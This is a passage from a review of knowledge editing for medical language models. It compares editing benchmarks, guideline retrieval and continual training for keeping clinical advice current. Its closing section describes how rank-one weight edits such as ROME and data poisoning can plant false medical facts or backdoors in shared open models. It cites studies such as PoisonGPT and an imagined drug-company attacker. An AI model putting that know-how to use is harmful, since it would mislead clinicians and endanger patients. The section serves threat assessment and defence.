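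MedMKEB also tests the edited model on a different image of the same condition, and MEND scored at least 97%. But the expected answer is still the false answer from the edit, so a model passes by calling another patient's nodule a pleural effusion. The locality test changes both the image and the question, so a model could pass both tests even if it answered "pleural effusion" to the edited question for every image.

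### MultiMedBench: another model's mistakes

*MultiMedBench* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), first released in 2025 as *MultiMedEdit*, used correct answers as the targets for edits. It kept only questions that one medical model, Radiology-Infer-Mini, had answered wrongly. The researchers edited three other models, which might have answered some of the questions correctly before editing.

The test set has 1,355 "understanding" questions, mostly about a single image, and 1,396 "reasoning" questions that require comparing several images. Three graduate-level annotators checked a 20% sample of the reworded questions, though the paper doesn't say whether they had medical training. All the edits left the vision encoder unchanged.

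These are the single-edit results (%) for the understanding questions:

| Method | Efficacy, LLaVA-OneVision | Paraphrase generality, LLaVA-OneVision | Efficacy, Qwen2-VL | Paraphrase generality, Qwen2-VL | Efficacy, HuatuoGPT | Paraphrase generality, HuatuoGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction in the prompt | 97.5 | 95.7 | 88.7 | 53.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| WISE | 50.6 | 51.2 | 52.6 | 45.9 | 89.2 | 81.6 |
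| LoRA | 45.5 | 44.6 | 18.5 | 17.6 | 90.3 | 88.7 |
| GRACE | 91.7 | 43.0 | 88.3 | 16.2 | 54.2 | 0.1 |

No method worked well on all three models, and GRACE lost most of its gains when the question was reworded. HuatuoGPT's score of 1.7% is suspicious because guessing on multiple-choice questions would score much higher. The model's answers may have been in a format the scoring didn't recognise.

WISE, LoRA and GRACE scored between 95% and 100% on locality, but the locality questions were about general knowledge and everyday photographs, for example what wood some cabinets were made of. Those scores don't show that an edited model can still read other X-rays. In runs of up to 1,000 successive edits on Qwen2-VL, the efficacy of these three methods rose and fell erratically.

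In one example, LLaVA-OneVision wrongly chose a disease of the large blood vessels for a scan that pointed to fatty liver. After a WISE edit, it chose the correct option, a metabolic disorder. Wen and colleagues conclude that editing the language model can correct reasoning about images. But the model may have learned only which option to choose for that question. Asking the same question with a scan of a healthy liver would show whether it was using the image.

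### M3Bench: the same question about a different patient

M3Bench includes this kind of test. Zhu, Wu and Shen (2026), in *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models*, assembled 16,276 questions about 1,398 images, half of them X-rays. Each edit corrects one of the model's own wrong answers. Language models extracted the finding, body part and scan type from existing datasets, and a program then matched cases that differed in one respect. The paper describes no check by clinicians.

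The researchers score "locality" as the share of previously right answers that stay right, and "generality" as the share of previously wrong answers that become right. Suppose a model gets six of ten related questions right before an edit. If three of those six stay right and one of the other four becomes right, locality is 50% and generality is 25%.

Three groups of tests go beyond the other benchmarks:

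- **Changed imaging.** The edit corrects a finding on one type of scan, such as an X-ray, and the test asks about the same disease on another, such as a CT scan. The paper also mentions new scanners and protocols, but the 113 edits in this set involve different scan types.
- **Combined findings.** The edit uses an image with one finding, and the test uses images where it appears alongside others. Of the 1,000 edits, 660 concern brain oedema (swelling). A separate set of 257 edits tests whether the model still recognises the other findings on an edited image.
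- **Change over time.** The edit corrects an answer about a patient's earlier chest X-ray, and the test asks about the follow-up, when the disease may have persisted, appeared or cleared. This set has 324 edits.

Zhu and colleagues tested MEND, LoRA, GRACE and BalancEdit. BalancEdit resembles GRACE but stores an edited copy of a layer for each correction and gives each correction its own radius. The table shows averages (%) over four medical models, after one edit and after 200 edits in a row. In the table, "corrected" means generality and "preserved" means locality.

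| Test | MEND, 1 | MEND, 200 | GRACE, 1 | GRACE, 200 | BalancEdit, 1 | BalancEdit, 200 | LoRA, 1 | LoRA, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 24 | 16 | 64 | 48 | 99 | 66 | 99 | 87 |
| Reworded question, corrected | 41 | 24 | 27 | 24 | 65 | 55 | 73 | 70 |
| Same finding in another image, corrected | 35 | 31 | 68 | 53 | 77 | 56 | 95 | 89 |
| Same question, unrelated image, preserved | 43 | 37 | 61 | 44 | 63 | 42 | 58 | 59 |
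| Other questions on the same image or disease, preserved | 67 | 36 | 67 | 51 | 88 | 67 | 77 | 8 |
| Other scan type, corrected | 9 | 11 | 6 | 10 | 13 | 34 | 26 | 50 |
| Other scan type, preserved | 81 | 71 | 94 | 84 | 88 | 73 | 87 | 54 |
| Combined findings, corrected | 14 | 7 | 18 | 18 | 22 | 25 | 40 | 48 |
| Combined findings, preserved | 6 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 37 | 37 | 37 | 26 |
| Follow-up image, preserved | 57 | 54 | 64 | 59 | 55 | 53 | 47 | 62 |

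### Which methods failed where

LoRA was the best at extending corrections to similar cases, but it also did some of the worst damage to other answers. After a single edit, it corrected 95% of the wrong answers for other images with the same finding. It also made 42% of the right answers wrong when the same question came with an unrelated image. One would expect this if the model had partly learned to answer from the question alone.

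After 200 LoRA edits, only 8% of the right answers to other questions about the same image or disease remained. On HuatuoGPT-Vision 7B, this figure was 81% after one edit, 68% after 50, 46% after 100 and 7% after 200. This decline is steeper than most declines in text-only models.

More edits probably didn't improve LoRA's transfer to other scan types, even though its score rose from 26% to 50%. After 200 edits, the models correctly answered 50% of the questions they had previously got wrong and 54% of those they had got right. Whether they had answered correctly before therefore made almost no difference, and on yes-or-no questions these scores would be no better than guessing. The paper doesn't report how many of the questions were yes-or-no.

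BalancEdit had the best overall score on all four medical models after 200 edits, but it rarely carried a correction over to images with several findings. In one case, it taught a model to identify a single brain lesion, but the model failed when the patient's scan showed a second lesion. In another, BalancEdit corrected a model that had missed a consolidation (an area of lung filled with fluid or pus) on a chest X-ray. The edit also made the model report consolidation on an X-ray taken three months later, which it had previously read correctly as healthy. This error could lead a doctor to keep treating a patient who had recovered.

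The scores for preserving other findings on the same image are hard to explain. MEND corrected only 24% of its targets after a single edit, yet apparently lost 94% of the right answers in this test. The questions or the scoring may be lowering every method's result. Running the unedited model through the same test would help show whether they are, since by definition it should score 100%.

### Do crowded vectors explain the failures?

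Zhu and colleagues think medical models are hard to edit because their internal vectors for different images and questions are so similar. They measured this with the mean resultant length, R:

R = ‖(x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N‖

where each x is a vector scaled to length one. R is 1 if all the vectors point the same way, and 0.71 for two vectors at right angles. For 4,000 pairs of medical images and texts, R was around 0.9 and the average cosine similarity around 0.8. The vectors form a narrow cone, so a change meant for one disease can easily affect others.

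To test this, the researchers edited HuatuoGPT-Vision 7B on brain and lung questions only. LoRA also shifted the average vectors for the heart and abdomen, while BalancEdit mostly moved those for the brain and lung. Medical training seems to narrow the cone, since R was 0.84 for Gemma and 0.89 for its medical version, MedGemma, on the same data. LoRA also did less damage to two general-purpose models, which kept 28% and 39% of their answers to other questions after 200 edits. These comparisons support the explanation, but the researchers didn't run the more direct test of editing the same model before and after medical training.

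Their account of BalancEdit is less convincing. They say it protects other answers because each correction activates only within its radius, which is

radius = (1 − α)d₊ + αd₋

where d₊ is the distance from the edited question to a rewording of it, d₋ is the distance to the same question with a black image, and α is a setting between 0 and 1. With invented distances of 0.02 and 0.40, raising α from 0.05 to 0.2 increases the radius from 0.039 to 0.096.

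The best value of α varied between models, and the researchers chose it using benchmark performance, which may inflate BalancEdit's results. At the values they chose, a stored correction activated for 97% of the unrelated images in LLaVA-Med and 98% in BioMed-Qwen. The radius therefore excluded almost none of these images in that test, so any protection must have come from something other than the radius.

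A larger radius also merges corrections. With 200 edits on HuatuoGPT-Vision 7B, an α of 0.01 produced 131 separate edited layers and 93% efficacy. At 0.5, all the corrections shared one layer and efficacy fell to 46.5%.

### Would editing the vision encoder help?

The researchers also combined BalancEdit's radius with LoRA adapters and varied which parts of HuatuoGPT-Vision 7B they edited. Editing only late layers of the language model gave an overall score of 0.45 out of 1. Also editing the projector raised the score to 0.49, but editing the vision encoder as well gave 0.48.

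This doesn't show that the encoder reads images well enough, because M3Bench doesn't separate visual errors from factual ones. Editing the encoder might help with the visual errors but also change answers that were wrong for other reasons. *X-Edit* (2026) addresses vision separately, using causal tracing and a null-space constraint to correct medical vision transformers, a type of network that many vision encoders use.

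### How the three benchmarks compare

| | MedMKEB | MultiMedBench | M3Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target of the edit | A false answer | The right answer to a question another model got wrong | The right answer to a question the edited model got wrong |
| Test of transfer | Another image of the same condition; related medical facts | None beyond rewording | Other patients, scan types and combinations of findings |
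| Test of locality | Unrelated medical questions and images | General knowledge and everyday photographs | The same question on other images; other questions on the same image or disease; follow-ups |
| Human checks | Three medical experts, all questions | Three graduate-level annotators, a sample of rewordings | None described |

On all three benchmarks, correcting the answer to the edited question did not guarantee success elsewhere, and no tested method did well on every measure. This agrees with the text-only results on treatment advice.

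The efficacy scores in MedMKEB and M3Bench, however, aren't comparable. MEND scored between 98% and 100% on three medical models in MedMKEB, but between 18% and 26% on versions of the same models in M3Bench. MedMKEB uses EasyEdit, which normally scores by teacher forcing. For M3Bench, Zhu and colleagues avoided this by writing their own scoring code and having the models write their answers unaided, which is closer to what a clinician would experience. MEND's training also differed, so scoring may not account for the whole gap.

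None of the benchmarks tests an error from a deployed system. M3Bench comes closest because its edits correct the model's own mistakes, but its images and answers come from public datasets. A hospital could build a more realistic test from misread scans in its own records, with radiologists confirming the right answers. It would also need to determine whether each mistake was visual or factual before choosing what to edit.

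## Is it better to retrieve the updated guideline than to edit the model?

For most clinical uses, retrieving the guideline is probably the better choice at present, as long as the search reliably finds the right passage. The best evidence comes from MedKIT, where no edit measurably improved treatment recommendations, but putting the correct evidence in the prompt raised their scores by 34 to 40 points. Some of that gain may have come from naming the treatments. Even with the right passage, a model can still misapply it.

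### The case for each

Retrieving guidelines leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it can't damage what the model has already learned. In MedKIT, retrieval changed accuracy on neighbouring facts by less than half a point on average, while the editing method MEMIT lowered it by 27 points. With retrieval, the answer can also cite a passage for a clinician to check. If a guideline turns out to be wrong, the developer can remove it from the library so that the model no longer receives it.

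A retrieval library can hold several versions of the same advice, whereas a weight edit leaves one answer for everyone. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) notes that diagnostic thresholds and approved drugs often differ between countries, and that models trained mostly on US text may default to US practice. With retrieval, a urologist in Madrid could get the European guideline and one in Boston the American one.

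Weight editing requires no search when a question is asked, so it can't retrieve the wrong page, adds no delay and leaves no second system to maintain. In principle, the correction is available even when a question contains few useful search terms, such as one that describes a patient but names no drug. GRACE and MedREK don't share these advantages because they have to look up their corrections. Weight edits can also affect answers about similar drugs by mistake.

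### Finding the right document

Thede and colleagues tested retrieval on the same five models they edited. Their library contained the abstracts of earlier cancer trials, and they added new ones week by week. BM25, a standard search method, ranks documents by the words they share with the question, giving rare words more weight. Dense retrieval turns the question and documents into vectors and picks the documents closest to the question. For each method, they placed the top three results in the prompt.

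The table shows how often those three results included the right abstract, and by how many percentage points the models' scores changed. The last column gives the change when the researchers supplied the right abstract themselves.

| Probe | Found by BM25 | Change with BM25 | Found by dense retrieval | Change with dense retrieval | Change with the right abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 40% | +11 | 27% | 0 | +28 |
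| Paraphrase | 49% | −1 | 33% | 0 | +19 |
| Reversed order | 40% | 0 | 29% | 0 | +23 |
| Open comparison | 32% | +1 | 35% | 0 | +19 |
| Recommendation | 0% | 0 | 3% | 0 | +40 |

On the direct question, BM25 produced only a small gain because it often failed to find the right abstract. Having the right abstract added 28 points, and BM25 found it 40% of the time, which predicts the 11-point gain the researchers observed. On recommendations, the search almost always failed because the request names only a disease and a setting, and many trials in the library match both. When the researchers started with an empty library and added only new trials, the search found the right abstract much more often.

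The rows in between don't fit this explanation. BM25 found the right abstract for 49% of the paraphrases, which should have added about 9 points, but accuracy fell slightly. Thede and colleagues attribute this to the search's sensitivity to wording, yet BM25 did better on the paraphrases than on the original questions. Perhaps the retrieved text never reached the models on these probes. Qwen-3's accuracy on the reversed question changed by 0.0 points with each of BM25, dense retrieval and IKE, which would be surprising if each had put different text in the prompt. If the text didn't reach the models, MedKIT's score changes are a fair test of retrieval only on the direct question, and IKE's failure on paraphrases may have the same cause.

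The researchers also let the models write their own search queries and refine them after seeing the first results. The models found more of the right abstracts this way but still did poorly. Some searches returned a trial on the right disease in the wrong setting, such as metastatic instead of adjuvant treatment. For irinotecan in colon cancer, that mistake would reverse the correct advice. In other cases, the model had the right abstract but couldn't turn the reported result into the comparison the question required.

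Guidelines should be easier to search than trial abstracts because guideline writers organize them by disease and setting, and a request for a recommendation includes both. MedKIT didn't test whether they are easier to search.

### Systems built to search guidelines

Several systems from 2026 do much more than MedKIT's simple search. *SentryLine* (Kumar, Najpande and colleagues, 2026) uses the "living guidelines" of the American Society of Clinical Oncology, which the society can revise at any time. It searches a hierarchy of guideline passages instead of comparing vectors. It cites sources within the answer and adds a note when a guideline has changed, so the model doesn't have to detect the revision on its own. With three different language models writing the answers, it outperformed four other retrieval methods and the society's own assistant.

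*ARCagent* (2026) covers ME/CFS (chronic fatigue syndrome), a condition on which guidelines conflict. Its library includes superseded and competing versions so that the system can detect where they disagree. The system answered 95.3% of the benchmark's questions correctly, 6.0 points more than a version that retrieved first and 17.5 points more than the best specialised medical model. The result covers a single condition, for which a developer can assemble every relevant guideline by hand.

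Retrieving the right passage matters as much as retrieving one at all. *ClinicBot* (2026) argues that ranking passages by similarity fails in medicine because a source's authority matters more than its wording. An old guideline and its replacement may match a question equally well. When a patient has several illnesses, the relevant guidelines may also contradict each other. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) warns that putting contradictory guidelines in the prompt can mislead even the strongest models.

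Earlier studies generally favour retrieval over an unaided model. *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) reviews several in which retrieval reduced invented claims and improved accuracy. *MDIA* (2026) cites a system built on guidelines from NICE, which issues them for England, that had 99.5% faithfulness and cut unsafe responses by 67%. Faithfulness normally means that an answer follows from the retrieved text, so a system could score well even if the guideline it retrieved was outdated. *MDIA* predicts that guideline retrieval would add only 3 to 5 points to its own system's score.

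Given these results, MedKIT's 40% is a poor estimate of what a well-built search can do. But each system was evaluated on a different test, and none of these comparisons includes an edited model.

### Recognising a revision and applying it

Zeng and colleagues tested what happens after a search has succeeded. Their benchmark, ChronoEvo (October 2026), contains 1,709 revisions to clinical recommendations from 308 pairs of guideline versions. They used GPT-5 to search the guideline series assembled by Guan and colleagues for pairs in which the later document clearly replaced the earlier one. GPT-5 then extracted 1,849 changes and, in a separate step, checked each against both texts to decide which to keep.

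The revisions fall into 12 types:

| Type of revision | Number |
|---|---|
| New recommendation | 541 |
| Change in diagnosis | 177 |
| Change in a procedure | 164 |
| Change in dose or schedule | 152 |
| Change in strength or certainty | 149 |
| Change in a threshold | 116 |
| Wider patient group | 104 |
| Change in monitoring | 76 |
| Removal | 75 |
| Replacement | 73 |
| Narrower patient group | 65 |
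| Other | 17 |

Each model received the topic, the old recommendation and its year, supporting passages from the new guideline, and a prompt to update the recommendation. GPT-5 then graded each answer on three main criteria. An answer recognised the revision if it reflected the direction of the change, and it was clinically correct if it was consistent with the new recommendation. It fully incorporated the revision if it included every clinically important part, such as the patient group, the dose and the strength of the advice.

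| Model | Recognised | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 91.3% | 82.4% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 89.8% | 78.0% | 58.2% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 91.9% | 80.7% | 57.7% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 92.5% | 86.0% | 55.1% |
| MedGemma-4B | 88.9% | 81.9% | 53.8% |
| MedGemma-27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
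| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 97.1% | 91.0% | 76.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, recognised almost every revision but fully incorporated only 77.9%. About one in twelve of its answers was clinically incorrect, even though it had the right passage. If a search found that passage 90% of the time, about 82% of the model's recommendations would be clinically correct and 70% complete, ignoring cases where it already knew the answer.

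The recognition scores are probably higher than they would be in practice. The prompt included both the old advice and the new evidence and asked for an update, while a clinician would normally just ask how to treat a patient. The researchers also graded only the answers written with the new evidence, so the grades don't show how much the evidence helped.

Larger models did better, but the gap between recognition and full incorporation hardly changed with size within a model family. The gap was 1.5 points smaller for Qwen3-32B than for Qwen3-4B, and the difference was not statistically significant.

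### Why the models left things out

Outdated advice accounts for at most a quarter of the failures. Qwen3-4B failed to fully incorporate 41.5% of the revisions, but it kept outdated content in only 5.9% of its answers and mixed incompatible old and new advice in 4.5%. The other common errors included omitted details, missing conditions, the wrong patient group and the wrong strength of recommendation.

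Zeng and colleagues also told Qwen3-4B to give the new evidence priority. The share of answers with outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. Full incorporation rose from 58.5% to 59.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The task itself may have caused some of the omissions. The researchers asked for a direct and concise recommendation, which encourages a model to leave out details, and longer recommendations were less likely to be reproduced in full. Asking separately for the patient group, dose, conditions and strength might work better, but the researchers didn't test this.

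An answer that omits part of a guideline revision can still be clinically correct, depending on what is missing. An orthopaedic surgeon and a cardiac surgeon reviewed 300 answers without seeing GPT-5's grades and settled their disagreements by discussion. They judged that 277 answers recognised the revision, 156 fully incorporated it and 238 were clinically correct. Of the 144 incomplete answers, 83 were still clinically correct and 61 were not. Full incorporation is therefore a stricter standard than clinical correctness, but nearly all the incorrect answers were also incomplete.

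The physicians' review also suggests that GPT-5 is slightly lenient, since it counted 57.3% of the answers as fully incorporated, while the physicians counted 52.0% of the same answers. These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark because the sample deliberately included extra revisions of certain types. Both reviewers were surgeons, but the guidelines cover many other specialties.

Replacements were the hardest type of revision for Qwen3-4B, which recognised 94.5% of them but fully incorporated only 41.1% (30 of 73). Removals were the easiest, with 72.0% fully incorporated (54 of 75). Only the difference between replacements and removals remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking of the other types is uncertain.

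The result for removals is encouraging for cases like sacituzumab govitecan, where a weight edit has no new object to insert. But ChronoEvo kept a removal only if the new guideline supported the updated position, so the new text must usually have indicated the change. When a guideline drops a drug without mentioning it, a search will find no passage about the change, and the model may repeat its old answer. The developer could avoid this by storing the list of changes with the guideline or by adding a short note that the recommendation no longer applies.

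### Training on the new guideline

Continual post-training is the third option, but early results were poor. *FineTuneBench* (2024) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, through commercial fine-tuning services. The models averaged 19% accuracy on questions that tested whether they had generalised updates to existing knowledge, including medical guidelines and changes to programming tools. The two Gemini models learned essentially nothing. All of these models are now old, so the 19% figure is mainly of historical interest.

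Training models on guideline decision trees did little better. *MedGUIDE* (2025) used 55 trees from US cancer guidelines as training text, and most models improved only marginally on its clinical questions. Meditron-7B nearly doubled its score, but from a low starting point.

In an August 2026 study of cancer updates, Huang and colleagues asked whether the form of the training material matters. They turned the same updates into short-answer, multiple-select, fill-in-the-blank and extended matching questions, and trained Qwen3-4B on 2,530 items of each type, using LoRA with the same settings. An extended matching question presents several patients with one shared list of options, so the model has to work out which recommendation suits each patient.

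They tested the models on SEER-Bench, which consists of 1,992 cancer cases from a US registry. Each case leaves out one part of the tumour's staging for the model to work out. HealthBench Professional, which draws on real conversations with clinicians, served as a check on general medical ability. They ran two retrieval methods and two editors on the same model:

| Method | Correct stage | Correct stage and reasoning | HealthBench Professional |
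|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 57.6% | 50.7% | 0.247 |
| Training, extended matching | 64.8% | 59.6% | 0.263 |
| Training, multiple-select | 61.7% | 55.1% | 0.243 |
| Training, fill-in-the-blank | 61.5% | 50.9% | 0.237 |
| Training, short-answer | 62.7% | 52.1% | 0.253 |
| Basic retrieval | 59.6% | 47.2% | 0.177 |
| CARE (retrieval) | 60.0% | 52.0% | 0.195 |
| RECIPE (retrieval-based editing) | 63.8% | 49.2% | 0.099 |
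| AlphaEdit (weight editing) | 57.9% | 48.0% | 0.087 |

Extended matching did best on all three measures. Its items contain 2.7 patients on average, so the model also saw more cases for the same amount of text. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers gave the other formats 6,882 items each, which required about 2.7 times as much training text. Extended matching still led, but its advantage over short-answer questions in naming the stage shrank to 1.4 points. On reasoning, it led the next best format by 3.4 points. Training on extended matching also raised staging accuracy by about 7 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 9 on Qwen3-14B.

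This is the closest published comparison of training, retrieval and editing on guideline updates, but it is weak evidence about updating. The researchers found that returning to an earlier staging rule would change the answer in only about 50 cases (2.5%). On those, extended matching raised accuracy from 56% to 62%, a difference of three cases. The gain on the other cases could come from practice in reasoning about cancer patients, which the training items provided but the retrieved passages did not.

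The comparison also puts retrieval at a disadvantage. Basic retrieval always added the three closest passages, even for HealthBench questions that the library may not have covered. Irrelevant text probably explains part of the drop from 0.247 to 0.177, and a system that could decline to retrieve might avoid that loss. RECIPE's fall to 0.099 is also suspicious, because RECIPE leaves the model's weights unchanged and is supposed to stay inactive on unrelated questions.

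Training did less well on MedKIT, where it didn't improve treatment recommendations. But the training material was short comparisons rather than worked patient cases, and nobody has tried extended matching on MedKIT.

### Audit, reversal and cost

| | Retrieval of guidelines | Weight editing | Continual post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit trail | The answer can cite a dated passage | The developer can log each edit, but the answer has no source attached | The developer can log the training data, but the answer has no source attached |
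| Reversal | Remove the document | Restore the saved weights and redo any later edits | Return to an earlier version, which also loses the rest of the batch |
| Cost | Almost nothing per update, but a longer prompt for every question | Seconds per edit with MEMIT, and no extra cost per question | Training time for each batch, and no extra cost per question |
| Offline use | Yes, with a local copy of the library | Yes | Yes |
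| Old beliefs | They stay in the weights and can compete with the passage | The edit changes one answer, but related old facts remain | Old facts outside the training material remain |

A citation makes an answer easier to check, but it doesn't prove that the model followed the source. Many of the incomplete answers in ChronoEvo could have carried an accurate citation. A clinician could catch the omission by reading the cited passage, but an edited model that gives no source doesn't allow this check.

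The table leaves out testing, which may take the most effort. Any change to the weights can affect any answer, so the developer has to retest the whole model. A new document affects only the questions that retrieve it, so the developer can concentrate on testing those. In MedKIT, updating the search library took almost no time, while WISE needed more than 100 seconds per update. Retrieval made each answer somewhat slower because of the longer prompts, but it was still far faster than GRACE, MEMOIR and WISE.

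Retrieval can also work offline, which weakens the case for editing models that are used without an internet connection. A library of guidelines is text and takes up little space compared with a language model, so a rural clinic could store both on one computer. But that computer would probably run a small model, and the open-weight models in ChronoEvo fully incorporated only 51% to 68% of the revisions they were given.

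It is less clear how well each method works when the model strongly holds an old belief. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* describes how a model may keep its outdated answer despite the new text or accept a flawed text over a correct belief. ChronoEvo can't isolate the effect of the model's own beliefs because the prompt also included the old recommendation.

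### Comparisons nobody has run

No published study appears to have compared a strong guideline search with a strong editor on the same revisions, model and patient cases. MedKIT came close by using the same model and facts for both, but it used a simple search over trial abstracts and didn't include edits that target a rationale. SentryLine and ARCagent have better searches but no edited models to compare them with.

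Researchers could use ChronoEvo to run the missing test with little new material. They could take revisions that a model gets wrong unaided, then give each one to the model in three ways: through a search of the full guideline library, as an edit, and as training material. They would ask about a patient without mentioning the old recommendation, and clinicians would grade whether each answer was correct and fully incorporated the revision. In a fourth condition, the prompt would already contain the right passage, which would show how much of retrieval's error came from the search.

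The methods could also be combined. Training or editing might weaken an outdated belief enough for the model to follow a retrieved passage more reliably, or it might make the model less likely to follow the next revision. A developer would need to test the combination over at least two successive versions of a guideline, because a correction that helps with the 2025 edition could itself be outdated in 2026 and interfere with the new edition.

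## Can weight editing plant false medical facts?

Weight editing can plant false medical facts, at least in a model's answers to direct questions. ROME's formula, for example, works for false answers as well as true ones. There is much less evidence that a planted falsehood would change a treatment decision.

The threat concerns open models, whose weights anyone can download. An attacker could alter a fact in such a model and share the altered copy, and a hospital or developer might build on it without knowing. Hospitals have good reason to use open models because they can run them on their own computers, without sending patient data to an outside company. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, point out that research groups also download models, adapt them and upload the results for others, so a falsehood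 could spread to many later versions. One attacker they imagine is a drug company promoting its product.

Researchers have already released such a copy publicly, though only as a demonstration. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* (Das, Tariq and colleagues, 2024) reports that the PoisonGPT project used ROME to alter GPT-J and put the result on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The medical studies below are all laboratory experiments.

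### A thousand false statements

Han and colleagues tested this threat in a paper in npj Digital Medicine. They used GPT-4o to help write 1,025 false biomedical statements, such as that insulin treats low blood sugar, when it lowers blood sugar further. They also wrote reworded prompts and prompts that raised the same subject in another context. A doctor checked 50 entries and found 47 consistent with the intended falsehood.

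The researchers edited four models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3 8B and the medical model Meditron, using the same kind of rank-one update as ROME. The update changed one matrix, which holds about 1.1% of a model's weights. It made the false completion much more probable and the true one less probable, even when the prompt was reworded. The falsehood also appeared in longer text. For example, an edited GPT-J described nitroprusside, a drug that lowers blood pressure, as a treatment for high blood sugar.

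The models' perplexity didn't change. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token)

This is weak evidence that an edit did no other harm, because one fact barely affects the average. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 10 on a text of 100,000 tokens, and an edit makes ten of those tokens a hundred times less likely. Perplexity rises only to about 10.005. The result does show, however, that a hospital couldn't rely on perplexity to detect a tampered model.

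In a test closer to clinical use, the researchers wrote 1,048 false statements linked to questions from the US medical licensing exam. After they edited Llama-3 8B with these statements, 36.0% of its answers changed. The original and edited models always chose the most probable next token, so the changes weren't random variation between runs. But the figure includes every changed answer, and some may have gone from wrong to right or from one wrong option to another. A sham edit for comparison would also have made the figure easier to interpret.

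The other measures of success were looser still. One counted the tokens that matched the false target. Another counted an edit as successful if it made the model's text even slightly more similar to the false statement. Similarity scores can also miss a negation, as with MolEdit's toxicity descriptions.

### BioGPT and later work

Das and colleagues had released a smaller study seven months earlier. They tried to make BioGPT recommend irrelevant drugs in answers about breast cancer, using both ROME and fine-tuning on poisoned examples. In one case, they tried to replace Tylenol as a pain treatment with mesna, a drug that protects the bladder during some chemotherapy. The models edited with ROME wrote less coherent text than the fine-tuned ones, which might make the tampering easier to notice. Han and colleagues found that their rank-one edits worked better than fine-tuning, but they compared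 target wording and the edits' side effects rather than fluency.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly added to the list of possible misuses. *Position* (2025), a paper on the safety risks of editing, adds planting bias and backdoors, hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input. It also describes experiments in which edited models spread falsehoods to unedited ones through conversation. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, from October 2025, examines other ways to manipulate medical models. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review from October 2026, includes direct changes to a model's parameters among the threats that standard testing can miss before a health system starts using the model.

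The most useful addition is a measurement of how far a planted fact travels. Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *EditRisk-Bench*, planted false general-knowledge facts and then asked questions that required combining several facts, one or more of them false. These are their results (%) for ROME:

| Model | Gives the planted answer | Gives it on related questions | Correct on multi-step questions, before the edit | Correct on multi-step questions, after the edit |
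|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 99.1 | 58.4 | 15.6 | 21.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2 | 53.9 | 21.5 | 24.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.4 | 56.0 | 16.7 | 18.3 |

An answer to a multi-step question counted as correct if it followed from the planted fact. The edits raised scores on these questions by only 2 to 5 points, even though a model passed if it answered any one of several rewordings correctly.

Plausible false edits may affect a model's answers to multi-step questions more than implausible ones do. When Mao and colleagues edited Llama3-8B with changes that resembled real-world updates, it scored 45.6% on the multi-step questions, although a higher starting score could explain some of the difference. If the same holds in medicine, an invented guideline revision would be more dangerous than an absurd claim.

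### Why planting looks easier than correcting

Han and colleagues' success seems to conflict with the studies on correcting errors. Chen and colleagues found that edits typically fixed fewer than half of a model's wrong answers, and in MedKIT no edit measurably improved treatment recommendations.

Differences between the tests explain much of the conflict. Han and colleagues measured target wording and text similarity, while Chen and colleagues required the model to reason to the correct option and MedKIT tested its advice on treatment. Editing methods also scored well on MedCF's false targets, where scores were again based on matching words. Mao and colleagues' false facts were likewise easy to plant but rarely carried over into multi-step answers. False facts don't seem to transfer better than true ones.

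Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, found a similar gap in models that were trained on false statements rather than edited. They trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and control models on the true versions. Each model then played a guessing game without being told that its answers would be used to make a decision. A board showed eight cities, and the model answered seven yes-or-no questions about whether the capital was in a given group of four. A fixed rule then picked the city that best fitted the answers.

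The models preferred the false capital on 95.8% to 100% of direct questions. In the game, their answers led to the false city only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the controls' answers. The rule can correct any single wrong answer, which explains part of this gap. But the gap was already present before the rule applied. The smallest model's answer to a single question that separated the two capitals favoured the false one on 42.4% of boards, compared with 27% to 29% for the controls.

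Counting only the planted answer also understates the harm. One model, Gemma-2-9B, lost 26.4 points of accuracy in the game, but choices of the false city rose by only 10.3 points, so the rest of the drop must have come from other mistakes. Perhaps a mixture of true and false answers pointed to a third city. In medicine, the equivalent would be a model recommending a drug that is neither the attacker's choice nor the guideline's.

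An attacker can do harm with a lower success rate than a developer needs to correct an error. If an edit changes the advice in 20 of 100 relevant cases, an attacker has given 20 patients wrong advice, while a developer using the same edit to remove a dangerous error has left 80 patients at risk.

An attacker has other advantages over a developer. They can choose which fact to change, while a developer has to correct whichever facts are wrong. They can always supply a definite new answer, whereas a guideline revision may remove the old answer without replacing it, as with sacituzumab govitecan. If an edit damages neighbouring facts, the developer has created a new danger, while an attacker may not care unless someone notices.

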